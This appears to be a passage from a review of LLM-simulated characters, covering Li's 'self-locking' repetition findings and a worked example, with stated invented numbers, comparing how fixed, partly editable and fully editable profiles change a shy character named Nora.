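The loop of memory and reflection can also keep a character too stable. Li (2026), in *AutoPersonas*, calls this "self-locking". New events keep appearing, but the character returns to the same places, relationships and unresolved decisions. Li, who works for the company Latrix, attributes this partly to the models' tendency to generate likely events and partly to the memories and summaries in every prompt, which make new events resemble old ones.

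In a test of eight models, each generated 40 days of a character's life at five events a day. Depending on the model, 79 to 88 percent of the broad themes were repetitions. Some repetition is realistic, since a real pharmacist also spends most weeks opening the shop, eating lunch and talking to the same people. Measuring people's diaries in the same way would show how much of this repetition is excessive.

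Latrix's remedy introduces new kinds of events and requires evidence before they change the character. In a 40-day comparison, it reduced repetition from 61.8 to 39.4 percent and raised the number of themes from 55 to 103. The company keeps the method secret, so nobody else can check which part of it works. A character who took up a random new interest every day would also do well on both measures, so better results don't necessarily mean the character has grown.

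Giving a character more freedom to change also brings back the risk, seen in *Evolving Agents* and AIvilization, that the changes will reflect the model's tendencies more than the character's experiences.

### A shy resident makes a friend

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the choice of profile could affect one character. Nora repairs books. Her seed description says she is shy and honest and avoids parties. Over a month she becomes close friends with her neighbor Ines, and they have dinner together every Thursday. She has no memorable contact with anyone else.

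Suppose the town runs with three kinds of profile. The fixed profile always contains the seed description, so the friendship exists only in Nora's memories. In the partly editable profile, her traits and values stay the same, as the trait adjectives did in Smallville, but the model can revise her relationships and habits. In the fully editable profile, the model can rewrite everything. At the end of the month, a researcher puts copies of each version of Nora into ten scenes with Ines and ten with strangers, and counts how often she starts a conversation.

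| Profile | What it says after a month | With Ines | With strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed description, first day | Shy; avoids parties | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fixed | Shy; avoids parties | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Partly editable | Shy; trusts Ines and has dinner with her on Thursdays | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fully editable | Used to be shy; has learned to open up and enjoys meeting people | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

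The Nora with the fixed profile is the most consistent and the least convincing. She treats her closest friend almost like a stranger, because the word "shy" is in every prompt with no mention of exceptions. The result could be better if the software reliably retrieved her memories of dinners with Ines, since Alisch and colleagues' memory swaps showed that memories can outweigh a fixed description.

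The Nora with the fully editable profile has changed in a way that the events of her month don't justify. She learned to trust one person, and the model turned this into a general liking for company. A higher threshold for reflection would only delay that edit. The same edit would be reasonable if she had gone to several of Ines's parties and enjoyed them. The designer could therefore require the model to cite relevant events before it changes a trait, and have a second model check whether those events support the change. Dinners with Ines, for example, would not support a claim about strangers.

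The partly editable profile gives the most believable result here, but common ways of measuring drift could make it look like a failure. Across all 20 scenes, this Nora starts 9 conversations, compared with 2 on the first day. A researcher who combined the scenes would conclude that she had become much more outgoing, although she is still just as shy with strangers. A judge that compared each line with the seed description might mark her relaxed talk with Ines as out of character, and so prefer the fixed Nora.

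This profile depends on the designer guessing correctly which parts of a person can change. If Nora became outgoing over several years, the profile would still describe her as shy. The model could also record a change of trait in an editable field, for example by writing under "habits" that she now feels at ease in any company. The prompt would then contain two conflicting descriptions of Nora, as can happen with a MicroVerse agent.
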